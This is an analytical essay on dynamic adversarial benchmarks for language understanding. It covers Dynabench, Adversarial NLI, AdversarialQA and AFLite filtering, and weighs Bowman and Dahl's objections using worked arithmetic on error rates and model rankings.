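Suppose writers submit 1,000 examples, the model disagrees with the writer on 200, and verifiers confirm the writer's label for 120 of those. The verified error rate is 120 / 1,000, or 12%. If stricter verifiers confirm only 80, the rate drops to 8% although the model is the same.

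The published figures are hard to interpret even with this definition. The table shows the rates in *Dynabench* alongside those in the papers on each task.

| Task | Rounds listed in 2021 | Examples | Verified error rate in *Dynabench* | Rate in the task's own paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% | 9.52% over R1 to R3 |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% | 44.0% to 59.4%, before validation |
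| Sentiment | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% | about 19% in the second round |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% | 36.6% over four rounds |

The 33.24% rate for NLI can't describe all 170,294 examples, because that would mean about 56,600 verified errors. Nie and colleagues had found only about 16,000 in the first three rounds, so even if every example in the fourth round had produced an error, the overall rate would be about 10%. The question answering rate can't describe all 36,406 questions either, because Bartolo and colleagues kept only questions that a model had already answered incorrectly.

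The sentiment figure may reflect how Dynabench counted sentences with mixed sentiment. The 19,975 sentences are exactly those in DynaSent's second round, and the majority of workers judged about 17% of them to be mixed, a label the model could not give. Counting all of those as errors would give a rate of about 36%. This is a guess, since Kiela and colleagues don't explain the differences. They warn that the rates may not be comparable across tasks, but still take them as clear evidence that language processing was far from solved. The lower NLI and sentiment figures support a weaker version of that claim.

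A bigger difficulty is that the rate also depends on the writers. Suppose plain statements fool model A 5% of the time and tricky ones 30%, while model B makes half as many errors on each kind. Novices test model A, and a fifth of their statements are tricky:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

Experienced writers test model B, and three fifths of theirs are tricky:

0.4 × 2.5% + 0.6 × 15% = 10%

The two models have the same error rate, although B is twice as reliable on each kind of statement. Kiela and colleagues expected this effect to be large and predicted that expert linguists would fool the models much more often than crowdworkers had.

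The verified error rate also depends on how many attempts writers are allowed per passage. Suppose half the passages are easy to exploit, so that each attempt has a 50% chance of fooling the model, and the other half are difficult, with a 5% chance. Writers stop once they succeed, and verifiers confirm every success. With a limit of five attempts per passage, the verified error rate is 18.5%. With a limit of ten, it falls to 14.0% even though the model and the writers are the same, because nearly all the extra attempts go to the difficult passages. The same effect could explain some of the fall in error rate after R1 of Adversarial NLI, when the limit doubled.

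Pay affects how hard annotators try and which strategies they use. Nie and colleagues raised payments as the rounds got harder. Bartolo and colleagues paid $2 for a task in which workers wrote up to five questions that beat the model. These tasks took about nine minutes on average against BiDAF and eleven to twelve against BERT and RoBERTa. Vidgen and colleagues paid £16 an hour. Even so, some of their annotators raised the error rate with little effort in the second round by reusing a sentence that fooled the model and changing only the group it named. The team banned such templates, partly because a model can learn them easily.

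Several of these influences can act at once, as the hate speech rounds show. Vidgen and colleagues think the falling error rate understates the models' progress, because the annotators became more skilled and wrote harder entries. But the annotators wrote the label-reversing edits without seeing the model's response, which probably made those entries less likely to fool it. The first round had no such edits, so adding them later could explain part of the drop from 54.7% to 34.3%. The rate hardly changed between the third and fourth rounds, which were much more alike.

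An outside test gives better evidence of progress. On HateCheck, a set of short test cases that probe specific weaknesses, accuracy rose from 60% for the first reference model to 95% for the last. This gain also needs some caution, because Vidgen and colleagues had given annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit in the second round, and HateCheck targets similar ones. They also point out that a good HateCheck score shows only that a model lacks particular weaknesses, not that it is strong in general.

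### Objections that the designers raised

Kiela and colleagues accept that people trying to fool a model may write unnatural text. Bartolo and colleagues had found that question answering models trained only on adversarial questions did worse on ordinary ones, while models trained on both kinds kept their ordinary performance or slightly improved it. Kiela and colleagues therefore recommend mixing adversarial and ordinary examples in both training and testing.

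DynaSent's editing method was another partial remedy. Potts and colleagues found that sentences workers had edited from real reviews were longer than those written from scratch, used a wider vocabulary and were more like the natural sentences of the first round. Dozens of the sentences written from scratch used the same trick of reporting someone else's opinion and then denying it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". The team kept such sentences out of the test set. Editing makes the wording more natural, but workers still choose what to write according to what fools the model.

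This raises the concern that the examples will reflect the reference model's peculiarities. Kiela and colleagues suggest having writers face several models with different architectures, and note that results on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically between models. The DynaSent results are more concerning. The first-round model had trained on none of the new data, yet it scored 56.8 on the second-round test. The newer model scored 33.3, because the team had selected the test sentences to bring it down to chance. This test therefore ranks the older model well above the newer one, although the newer one was far better on the first round and about as good on one of the three outside tests.

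Kiela and colleagues concede that they can't account for models that don't exist yet, and call this "a very valid criticism". They assume that a group of good current models makes errors similar enough to those of future models, but say they have no guarantee of this.

Writers might also concentrate on one weakness until newer models can no longer handle an older one. To detect this, Kiela and colleagues would test every model on all earlier rounds and on good fixed tests, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. This is sensible, but it means a dynamic benchmark still relies partly on fixed test sets.

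Kiela and colleagues also had to explain how researchers could compare results on a test that keeps changing. Their precedent is WMT, a machine translation competition with a new test each year, where researchers accept that a score from 2016 isn't comparable with one from 2014. That works for ranking systems evaluated on the same test, but it doesn't help measure progress over several years, which a falling error rate is supposed to show. A better answer is to keep old models available and run them on new rounds, which they also planned to do.

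Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and validating an example at about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MNLI and $1.00 for Adversarial NLI. They call the higher price a bet that each example will be worth more and that the benchmark will last longer. Finding each error becomes more expensive as models improve. The verified error rates Nie and colleagues reported work out to between five and six submissions per verified error in R1 and more than twelve in R2.

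### From collecting examples to hosting benchmarks

The platform soon expanded. Facebook AI's *Dynaboard* (2021) announced a system that evaluates uploaded models by combining accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness into one score, with weights that users choose. The question answering leaderboard shows why these measures need to be read together, since a system can be very stable but almost useless. One baseline, which returned the whole passage as its answer to every question, had the third-highest robustness score of the ten systems shown, at 91.6, but an F1 score of only 6.0.

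Facebook AI (2021) introduced Dynatask in September, which let other researchers set up their own tasks. Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022) explain in *Dynatask* that adding a task used to take months of programming. Now a researcher writes a short file that specifies the inputs, outputs and measures, and the software uses it to generate the pages where people write and check examples. The researcher can then upload new passages and better models and start another round.

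Dynatask made tests technically easier to renew but left open who would fund the work. When Dynabench launched in 2020, Meta AI promised to pay annotators for the first four tasks. Under Dynatask, the researchers who owned a task had to find and pay their own annotators. Thrush and colleagues counted 24 tasks, 38 rounds and 559,229 examples by 2022, but some tasks involved no adversarial writing. A machine translation competition used only the leaderboard and model evaluation, and an image labelling task accepted sets of training data.

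Bowman, one of the method's main critics, gave a keynote at a 2022 workshop on dynamic adversarial data collection. He argued that adversarially collected test sets do not work as benchmarks, though he thought the method could be useful for collecting training data.

By then responsibility for Dynabench was moving to MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its tests of machine learning hardware, which formed a working group to develop the platform. In March 2023 Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking* named MLCommons as the host and described the platform as focused on leaderboards for data sets and for methods of selecting data. MLCommons later put Dynabench and DataPerf, a series of competitions of this kind, under one research group. In late 2024 MLCommons' *Data-centric ML Research Working Group* listed the group's plans to support the existing tasks, add three a year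 and find a sustainable way to fund the research.

In mid-2025 MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* still listed dynamic adversarial collection among the group's methods and Dynabench as its platform. MLCommons is therefore the most likely operator in 2026, but it is unclear whether people still write language understanding examples there. The final number of rounds for each original task is also uncertain. The founding papers document three rounds for NLI, one for question answering, two for sentiment and four for hate speech. Kiela and colleagues list one more round each for NLI, question answering and sentiment, and the 2022 total of 38 rounds is not broken down by task.

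## The objection that collecting a model's failures hides what a test should measure

The year before his keynote, Bowman and George Dahl of Google published a detailed case against adversarially collected benchmarks. They agree with Dynabench's designers that ordinary tests had saturated and that high-scoring models still failed on simple cases. But they reject the remedy, writing that collecting examples that current models get wrong is "neither necessary nor sufficient to create a useful benchmark".

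Collecting a model's failures isn't necessary for making a useful test, because people can write a difficult test without consulting a model. It isn't sufficient either, because the low scores come from the selection. However good a model is, it will score 0% on a test built entirely from its own errors. The objection is to the resulting test sets, not to the search for errors. In a 2021 talk about Bowman and Dahl's paper, Bowman called the method a promising way to spot problems in a model's behaviour.

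Bowman and Dahl want a benchmark to measure how well a system does a particular task, in a particular variety of language and on particular subject matter. They set four criteria:

- A clearly higher score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task (validity). The test must therefore cover the full range of language and skills that the task requires, without artefacts that let a system score well by other means.
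- The labels should be correct and unambiguous.
- The test should be large and difficult enough to detect any difference between systems that matters (statistical power).
- Of two otherwise equal systems, the test should favour the one without harmful social biases.

They believed that no existing benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four. They explicitly argued against adversarial collection on grounds of validity, with one argument about incentives and another about coverage.

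### Winning by making different mistakes

Suppose models A and B each miss 10 of 100 questions, but never the same ones. On a test built from A's ten misses, A scores 0% and B scores 100%, although both score 90% on the full set. Building the test from B's misses instead would reverse the scores.

This extreme result depends on the models' errors not overlapping. If the models share k errors, B scores (10 − k) / 10 on A's errors. The last column of the table shows the result of pooling both models' errors in the test.

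| Errors in common | A on A's errors | B on A's errors | Either model on the pooled errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| 5 | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| 9 | 0% | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the models' errors were unrelated, we would expect them to share one error, since B misses one question in ten. B's undeserved lead shrinks as they share more errors. If they share every error, the test correctly ranks them as equal but gives both 0%, even though each answers 90% of the original questions correctly.

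Leaving the reference model out of the ranking doesn't solve the problem. Suppose model C misses five of the hundred questions, all of which A also missed, while model D misses twenty, including five that A missed. Both score 50% on the test built from A's errors, although D made four times as many mistakes on the full set.

A researcher can therefore climb the leaderboard with a model that makes different errors rather than fewer. Bowman and Dahl give the hypothetical example of pretraining a model only on text that the reference model had not seen, so that the two models share fewer peculiar mistakes. In his keynote at the DADC Workshop (2022), a meeting on dynamic adversarial data collection, Bowman argued that adversarial selection of examples can "arbitrarily shift the rankings of models" against systems similar to the current best. This matters because much research consists of improving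 the current best system.

How serious this problem is in practice depends on how much real models' errors overlap. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found partial overlap. Collecting a stronger model's failures lowered scores for models in general, but it lowered that model's own score disproportionately.

Absolute scores are also easy to misread. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, cites papers that used Adversarial NLI as evidence that language models ignore negation or struggle with numerical reasoning, without mentioning how writers had chosen the examples. He calls absolute scores on such tests meaningless as measures of ability, and asks researchers who report a failure to say whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one. "Meaningless" fits low scores better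 than high ones, because a low score may only reflect the tested model's similarity to the reference model, while a model that gets nearly all of a well-checked test right can at least handle those examples.

Kiela and colleagues mainly addressed the problem of a single reference model by using several. This helps because A and B get equal scores again, as the pooled column shows. However, a new model that made ten errors, none shared with A or B, would score 100% on the pooled test. Using several reference models makes the comparison fairer among those models, but not between them and other models.

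The choice of models in an ensemble also matters. The ensembles of RoBERTa copies in R2 and R3 of Adversarial NLI scored well below chance on their own rounds, so Nie and colleagues concluded that writers had found weaknesses common to that class of model. Combining near-copies may therefore do little to help a comparison between RoBERTa and a different kind of model. Dynabench's fourth NLI round improved on this by using two architectures, but *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI* (Kiela, 2022) still listed ensembles among the questions that needed more work.

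*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) proposes a definition of an adversarial test that depends less on one model. It estimates the skill of many people and models from their answers, then rates a test by how far skilled people outperform skilled models. Bamboogle, a set of questions meant to be difficult for models, was easier for models than for people on this measure.

Changing the reference model each round works much like pooling errors. Model A is at a disadvantage in one round and model B in the next, so their disadvantages balance out if all the rounds count. The newest model keeps its advantage until writers have written examples against it. The verified error rate avoids this problem because each model is tested on examples written against it, but differences between writers then affect the comparison.

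Reporting ordinary test scores alongside adversarial ones addresses the example of C and D, because the ordinary scores are 95% for one and 80% for the other. This helps less when models already score near the maximum on the ordinary test.

### Skills that drop out of the test

Fifteen of D's twenty errors are on questions that A answered correctly, so the test leaves those questions out. If all fifteen depended on negation, which A had mastered, D's adversarial score would not show that it had lost the skill. Bowman and Dahl call this selection "mode-seeking" because it concentrates on the reference model's failures instead of covering the whole task.

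The loss of coverage is usually less complete than in this example, because a difficult sentence tends to require several skills at once. In R1 of Adversarial NLI, the percentages Williams and colleagues reported for five broad types of inference add up to about 185%, so the average example needed nearly two types. A skill that the reference model has mastered can therefore remain in the test as one part of a harder problem. Human writers can also introduce new material. But the procedure doesn't ensure that every important skill remains in the test and appears often enough to affect the score.

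Kiela and colleagues score models on all earlier rounds and also rely on people eventually finding any weakness a model has. If a new model had lost the ability to handle negation, a later round should expose it. This is a good answer while collection continues with enough writers and rounds, but it doesn't add the missing questions to a published test set.

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) analysed the live process mathematically, partly in response to Bowman and Dahl. In their idealised version, writers find all the current model's errors. Researchers then train a new model on a mixture of the original examples and the errors from every round so far, and can reduce its error rate on that mixture to a small level ε. If the original examples represent the task well, a majority vote of the models from three rounds has an error rate on the order of ε². If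 ε is 5%, ε² is 0.25%, although constant factors make the actual guarantee looser. In some cases, no number of further rounds brings the error below that order.

The reason is forgetting, in which a model loses accuracy on earlier examples as new ones are added. If the original examples and each round of errors have equal weight in the mixture, the original examples make up a tenth of it after nine rounds. A model that errs on 5% of the mixture could then get half of the original examples wrong. The mathematical result describes a worst case, but when Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 50 times on SNLI with small models, the combined error stayed above zero even though a perfect score was possible.

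The same arithmetic applies to the proposal to score models on every round. If ordinary examples make up one of ten equal parts of a test, a model that fails half of them loses only five percentage points overall. The score on ordinary examples therefore has to be reported separately.

Facebook AI's Dynaboard made it possible to report ordinary and adversarial results separately for some tasks. For NLI, it ranked models on SNLI, two MNLI sets and the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. But its hate speech ranking used only the data from Vidgen and colleagues' adversarial project. For tasks with a good ordinary test, separate reporting largely meets the coverage objection because the ordinary test provides the coverage. Relying on the ordinary test in this way is close to what Bowman and Dahl recommend.

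### Labels, size and bias

Selecting examples that a model gets wrong also tends to select examples with wrong labels. Suppose 5 of 100 candidate examples are mislabelled, and a model gets 90% of the other 95 right. If it gives the sensible answer to the five mislabelled examples, those count as errors. On average, the model has 14.5 apparent errors, about a third of which are mistakes in the labels. For a better model that gets 98% of the correctly labelled examples right, nearly three quarters of the apparent errors are mistakes in the labels.

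Having other people verify the examples removes many of these, and adversarial projects often check their test examples more thoroughly than ordinary ones do. Legitimate disagreement is harder to deal with. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some officials have argued yes. Bowman and Dahl also cite a study of several NLI data sets that found significant ambiguity in about 20% of examples. Bowman points out that even a perfectly careful person sometimes disagrees with the majority label, and would score 0% on a test made up only of those examples.

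Changing the reference model doesn't solve these problems. In Shirali and colleagues' theoretical model, if the share of randomly labelled examples is larger than ε, they soon make up a substantial part of the data, because no model can learn to predict them. The useful response is to check the examples carefully, which ordinary tests also require.

Adversarial collection does better on statistical power. Bowman and Dahl say that a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. They estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1%, which also removes one in twenty errors, takes about a hundred times as much data. That may be too high, because scores near 100% vary less from sample to sample. A rough calculation that treats the two scores as independent gives about twelve times as much, which would still require a very large test.

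A test made of the older model's errors magnifies the same improvement. If the new model fixes one in twenty of those errors, it scores 5% and the older model scores 0%, a difference that a test of a thousand examples can easily detect. But the test can't detect new errors that the new model makes elsewhere. Size still matters for harder tests, since a score near 50% on the 1,000 examples of R1 or R2 has a margin of error of about three points either way.

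Asking people to fool a model gives no general protection against bias. Writers may notice that a stereotype misleads the model and use it, but nothing requires them to look for stereotypes. Bowman and Dahl know of no reliable way to remove bias from a data set, so they recommend running separate bias tests with every system evaluation. They add that requiring a test may not be enough. SuperGLUE required users to run Winogender, which checks whether irrelevant gender information affects how a model interprets a sentence, but most papers with SuperGLUE results left out the Winogender scores.

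Dynaboard partly met this criterion with its fairness score. To compute the score, it swapped words such as "he" for "they", or names such as "James" for "Jamal", and checked whether the model's answer changed. Facebook AI acknowledged that such an imperfect measure could give people a false sense of fairness. A leaderboard for ordinary tests could use the same check, so the check is an advantage of Dynaboard rather than of adversarial collection.

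### Better ordinary tests and contests between systems

Bowman and Dahl would put the effort into improving ordinary tests instead. They suggest combining crowdworkers with experts, who could add missing kinds of example, to improve coverage and reduce artefacts. They cite OCNLI, a Chinese NLI data set whose quality improved partly through bonuses for avoiding overused words and constructions. They would collect many labels for each ambiguous example, then either discard it or test whether models can predict how people's answers divide.

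They estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million at $15 an hour, even on optimistic assumptions. Their replacement for adversarial tests is also less complete than their case against those tests, because they admit that convincing evidence of validity would be hard to get and that the best way to involve experts remains unclear.

They do see a role for adversaries in periodic contests. The organisers would compare how hard it is to find valid examples that fool each system, rather than giving every system the examples that fooled one of them. Suppose the same writers spend equal time on two systems and find 30 valid errors in one and 15 in the other. The second was harder to fool, and neither system gained an advantage by making different mistakes from the other. Researchers would still use an ordinary test for regular evaluation and for checking coverage.

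This is close to Dynabench's original purpose. At its launch, Meta AI claimed that how easily people fool a system indicates its quality better than a fixed test does. The contest makes comparisons between systems fairer by having the same writers work against each one under the same conditions.

Under the rules in the DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022), each team in the first track of the competition submitted 100 questions against the same question answering model, and the team with the highest verified error rate won. The track therefore ranked teams of writers rather than systems. According to the *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection*, the winning team used a systematic, linguistically informed approach and reported an error rate of 62%, pending validation. The organisers planned to use the questions to evaluate entries in the other tracks,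 which would again test new systems on questions written against an older one.

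## Whether the examples are hard for every model or mainly for the one they were written against

Bowman and Dahl's objection is most damaging if the examples that fool one model are easy for others. Testing this requires other models' scores, because selecting the reference model's errors keeps its own score close to zero either way. If the examples are hard in general, other models should also do badly on them, but if they exploit the reference model's quirks, other models should do about as well on them as on the same writers' other submissions.

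Even models that the examples were not written against did much worse on adversarial tests than on ordinary ones. The model they were written against, and others built on the same pretrained network, usually did worse still. This extra drop was small compared with the overall drop, but it was often large enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

### Retrained copies of the reference model

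The closest comparison is between a reference model and a retrained version of it. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo and colleagues) retrained each of its three reference models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, ten times on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The original models had answered none of the questions written against them exactly right. On average, the retrained BiDAF answered 11.6% of its test questions exactly right, BERT 18.9% and RoBERTa 16.1%.

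Those questions had fooled the original models because of accidents in a single training run. A rival model's score of 15% on them is therefore not evidence that it is better than the reference model, since a retrained copy of the reference model would score about the same. Bartolo and colleagues suggested using several reference models to reduce the dependence on a single copy.

Nie and colleagues used ensembles of RoBERTa copies in R2 and R3 of Adversarial NLI. One copy can get an example right that another got wrong, which is why these reference models scored 19.3% on R2 and 20.4% on R3 instead of zero.

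### Rereading the Adversarial NLI results

The table groups models from Nie and colleagues that had similar training data. All of them were trained on SNLI and MNLI, and the second column lists the additional training data. Scores are percentages, and an asterisk marks a reference model's score on its own round.

| Model | Added training data | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 0.0* | 28.9 | 28.8 |
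| RoBERTa | none | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| BERT | R1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| RoBERTa | FEVER, R1 | 68.7 | 19.3* | 22.0 |
| BERT | R1, R2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| RoBERTa | FEVER, R1, R2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4* |
| BERT | FEVER, all rounds | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | FEVER, all rounds | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | FEVER, all rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

On R1, BERT scored 0% and RoBERTa, trained on the same data, scored 47.6%. If the two models' mistakes had been unrelated, RoBERTa would have done as well on these examples as on everything else the R1 writers submitted. Its score would then probably have been above 70%, because BERT got about 70% of the submissions right even though the writers were trying to make it fail, and RoBERTa is the stronger model. BERT's failures were therefore unusually hard for RoBERTa too, although it got nearly half of them right.

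In R2 and R3 the writers were trying to fool RoBERTa, so BERT's scores help show whether the examples were also hard for other models. BERT scored 32.6% on R2 after training on R1, and 33.4% on R3 after training on R1 and R2. Guessing would score about the same, which is strong evidence that the difficulty was not limited to RoBERTa. But BERT also scored 13 points higher than the RoBERTa reference models on each round, despite being weaker on SNLI and MNLI. This is evidence that the examples were harder for RoBERTa than for BERT.

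The examples were also hard for models other than the exact ones they were written against. A RoBERTa fine-tuned only on SNLI and MNLI scored 22.1% on R3, compared with 28.8% for BERT with the same training data. The writers hadn't worked against that version of RoBERTa, so its low score probably reflects weaknesses that came from pretraining or the network's design. BERT also scored below chance, so it seems to have made some of the same mistakes as RoBERTa.

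These comparisons depend on how precise the scores are. The standard error of a score p on a test with n examples is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score near 33% on the 1,200 examples of R3 has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 2.7 points either way. BERT's 33.4% is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, but its 28.8% is probably worse than guessing. The margin for the difference between two models that score near 46% is about 4 points if their errors are unrelated, and smaller if they tend to get the same examples right.

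Nie and colleagues claim more than their table supports. They write that BERT and XLNet both outperformed the RoBERTa reference models for R2 and R3, and infer that the three models have different weaknesses. But the BERT and XLNet they cite had trained on all three rounds, while the RoBERTa they cite had not trained on R3, so its lower score there is unsurprising. With identical training data, BERT was slightly behind RoBERTa on both rounds, and only XLNet was ahead, by 1.8 points on R2 and 3.9 on R3. The R2 lead is well within the margin of error, and the R3 lead is borderline.

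Adding the R3 training data raised RoBERTa's R3 score from 20.4% to 44.4%, so more examples fixed a good deal of its difficulty with these rounds, despite the paper's claim that more examples alone cannot fix it.

The conclusion that BERT and RoBERTa have different weaknesses still looks right, though for a reason the paper doesn't give. With identical training data, RoBERTa led BERT by 16.4 points on R1, which was written against BERT, but by less than a point on R2 and R3, which were written against RoBERTa. It led by 5 points on MNLI, which was written against neither. The lead may have narrowed partly because R2 and R3 were hard for all models, leaving less room for differences between them.

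ALBERT's results are harder to explain that way. Nie and colleagues later released versions of several models trained on the same mix of data. ALBERT and RoBERTa tied at 73.6% on R1, but ALBERT led by 9.3 points on R2 and 7.9 on R3. Both leads are well outside the margin of error. ALBERT may be better at the kinds of inference that became more common in later rounds, but the same pattern would appear if those rounds were harder for RoBERTa because they were written against it.

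### Three question sets written against three models

Adversarial NLI is poorly suited to this question because much besides the reference model changed between rounds. *Beat the AI* is better suited because Bartolo and colleagues gave writers the same instructions for all three reference models, drew the passages from the same source and trained every model on SQuAD. The combined data set, now usually called AdversarialQA, has a 1,000-question test set for each reference model, so each model's score on questions written against it can be compared directly with its scores on questions written against the other two.

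The table gives average F1 scores for the three models after training on SQuAD alone. An asterisk marks a model's score on questions written against an earlier copy of itself.

| Model | Ordinary SQuAD questions | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3* | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9* | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7* |

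Most of the difficulty was shared by both models. BERT scored 58 points lower on the questions written against RoBERTa than on the ordinary ones, and RoBERTa scored 43 points lower on those written against BERT. Neither drop can be due to writers targeting the model that took the test.

Comparing BERT with RoBERTa shows the penalty a model takes on questions written against it. The two scored almost the same on ordinary questions, but RoBERTa led by 7.6 points on questions written against BERT, and BERT led by 2.2 on questions written against RoBERTa. The gap between them therefore shifted by 9.8 points depending on which model the questions were written against. If the penalty was the same for both models, it was about five points each.

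This estimate is rough. BERT's 35.9 on its own questions is higher than the average of 29.4 for the retrained copies described above, so the two experiments probably used slightly different training settings. Using 29.4 instead would raise the penalty to about eight points, which is still much smaller than the drop the two models shared.

RoBERTa's drop on the questions written against it can be split up in the same way. A retrained RoBERTa scored 86.3 on ordinary questions and 26.7 on those written against RoBERTa, while the original copy scored 5.9 on the latter. Of the total drop of about 80 points, roughly 55 would have affected a similar model that nobody had targeted. About five more were specific to RoBERTa models in general, and about 20 were specific to the original copy. BERT and RoBERTa are very similar, though, so a less similar model's score might have dropped less.

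Questions that fool a strong model are usually hard for weaker ones, but the reverse often isn't true. BiDAF, the weakest of the three models, did even worse on the questions written against BERT and RoBERTa than on those written against itself. The stronger models did quite well on the questions written against BiDAF, with RoBERTa reaching 64.3. A test written against a weak model can therefore become outdated quickly, which Bartolo and colleagues identify as a risk of the method.

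Differences between the questions may explain why some of the difficulty was general. On average, a SQuAD question shared a run of three consecutive words with its passage, which a model can use to locate the answer. The average run was about two words for the adversarial questions, and questions with less overlap were harder for all three models. In the 100 questions that Bartolo and colleagues examined from each set, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions but only 8% of those written against BiDAF. Questions that required combining several pieces of information became more common as the reference model got stronger.

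Other differences between the sets look specific to the model each set was written against. Williams and colleagues expected writers to explore many kinds of inference and then converge on those hardest for a particular model. Something like this happened with comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger. They made up 11% of the sample written against BiDAF, but 1% of the BERT sample and 3% of the RoBERTa sample. BiDAF also scored much lower than the other two on DROP, a separate reading test in which comparisons are common. The samples are small, but writers apparently found a weakness in BiDAF that the newer models largely lacked.

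Training RoBERTa on questions written against BiDAF also made it much better at questions written against RoBERTa, which wouldn't happen if each set consisted of one model's quirks. Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions at a time and tested it on the questions written against it. It scored 22.1 after training on SQuAD questions, 39.9 after training on questions written against BiDAF, and 41.0 after training on questions written against RoBERTa. Training on questions written against BiDAF therefore gave nearly all the benefit of training on those written against RoBERTa.

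Even after BERT and RoBERTa had both trained on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, each scored lower than the other on the questions written against it. On the questions written against BERT, RoBERTa scored 65.1 and BERT 62.2. On those written against RoBERTa, BERT scored 54.2 and RoBERTa 52.7. RoBERTa's lead of 2.9 points thus became a deficit of 1.5, a swing of 4.4 points, which is less than half the earlier swing. Bartolo and colleagues take this reversal as a sign that each type of model may have weaknesses of its own.

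### Filtering the same test with eighteen models

Two or three reference models are too few to establish a general pattern, and paying people to write a new test against each of many models would be expensive. Filtering costs much less because researchers can reuse the same pool of examples with each reference model. Phang and colleagues did this with 18 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. The largest had about 1.5 billion parameters. They filtered MNLI, SNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

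They used AFLite, an algorithm that Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced in 2020. It removes examples whose answers are easy to recover from the reference model's internal representation of the text. For MNLI, the procedure works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the reference model on a tenth of the training data, then use it to turn each training and test example into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers to predict the label from these numbers, each on a different random sample of 50,000 training examples.
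3. Run all 64 classifiers on every remaining test example, and remove the example if at least 48 of them (75%) get it right.
4. Remove up to 10,000 of the training examples that the classifiers find easiest to predict, and return to step 2. Stop when there are fewer than 10,000 easy ones left to remove.

Researchers normally apply AFLite to a whole data set before splitting it into training and test examples. Phang and colleagues changed the method so that the test examples never influenced its classifiers. They also fine-tuned a second version of all 18 models and ran these on the test examples that survived filtering. A model tested on its own filtered set was therefore a different network from the one used to filter it, though both were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

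In most cases the first round of filtering removed more than half the test. The remaining examples were harder for nearly every model, and stronger reference models produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after Phang and colleagues filtered it with the strongest version of DeBERTa. Guessing gives about 33%. If filtering had mainly selected examples that were hard for one model, the other 17 models' scores would have changed much less. Scores also fell on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, but most models stayed far above chance. Phang and colleagues suspect that these tests were harder to begin with, so the classifiers found fewer easy examples to remove.

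The weakest models were a partial exception, doing slightly better on MNLI, SNLI and SocialIQA when a stronger model did the filtering. One explanation Phang and colleagues offer is that weak models share some simple rules of thumb. Filtering with a weak model keeps the examples that violate those rules, which other weak models then get wrong. A stronger model gets many of these examples right, so it filters them out.

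Part of the general drop reflects doubtful labels. Each MNLI and SNLI test example has labels from five people, and its official label is the one that at least three of them chose. On the full MNLI test, an average of 88.5% of the individual labels matched the official one. This fell to 87.2% after filtering with the weakest model and to 73.2% after filtering with the strongest. On SNLI the figures were 88.1%, 85.8% and 73.2%. For the examples removed in the first pass, about 90% of the labels matched, whichever model did the filtering.

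Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the low-agreement examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but disagreement among annotators can't explain the whole drop in accuracy. After MNLI was filtered with the strongest model, a typical annotator's label still matched the official one about 73% of the time, while no model exceeded 45%. The annotators have a small advantage because their votes helped determine the official label, but it isn't enough to explain the gap.

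### Which rankings hold up

A test can be hard for every model and still rank them badly. Phang and colleagues ranked the 18 models by their scores on each filtered test and found that the order changed with the choice of reference model, even when they ignored models that shared a pretrained base with it. The distortion was worst on MNLI and SNLI after filtering with strong models. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

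Much of this instability may be noise, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. After the strongest filtering, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on MNLI, so models next to each other in the ranking were an average of 0.6 points apart. If a thousand examples had remained, each score would have had a margin of error of about three points. The order was fragile even before filtering, since the six strongest models scored between 89.6% and 90.8% on the full MNLI test. On the full Cosmos QA test, those six ranged from 74.4% to 87.6%, which helps explain why the order was more stable there.

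Phang and colleagues compared each reference model's rank on the full test with its rank after the same pretrained model was used to filter the examples. Apart from the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall, models typically dropped several places, and none rose. Noise doesn't explain this pattern, because random variation would have moved some of the middle-ranked models up. The number of places exaggerates the effect where scores are close together, but the direction is consistent.

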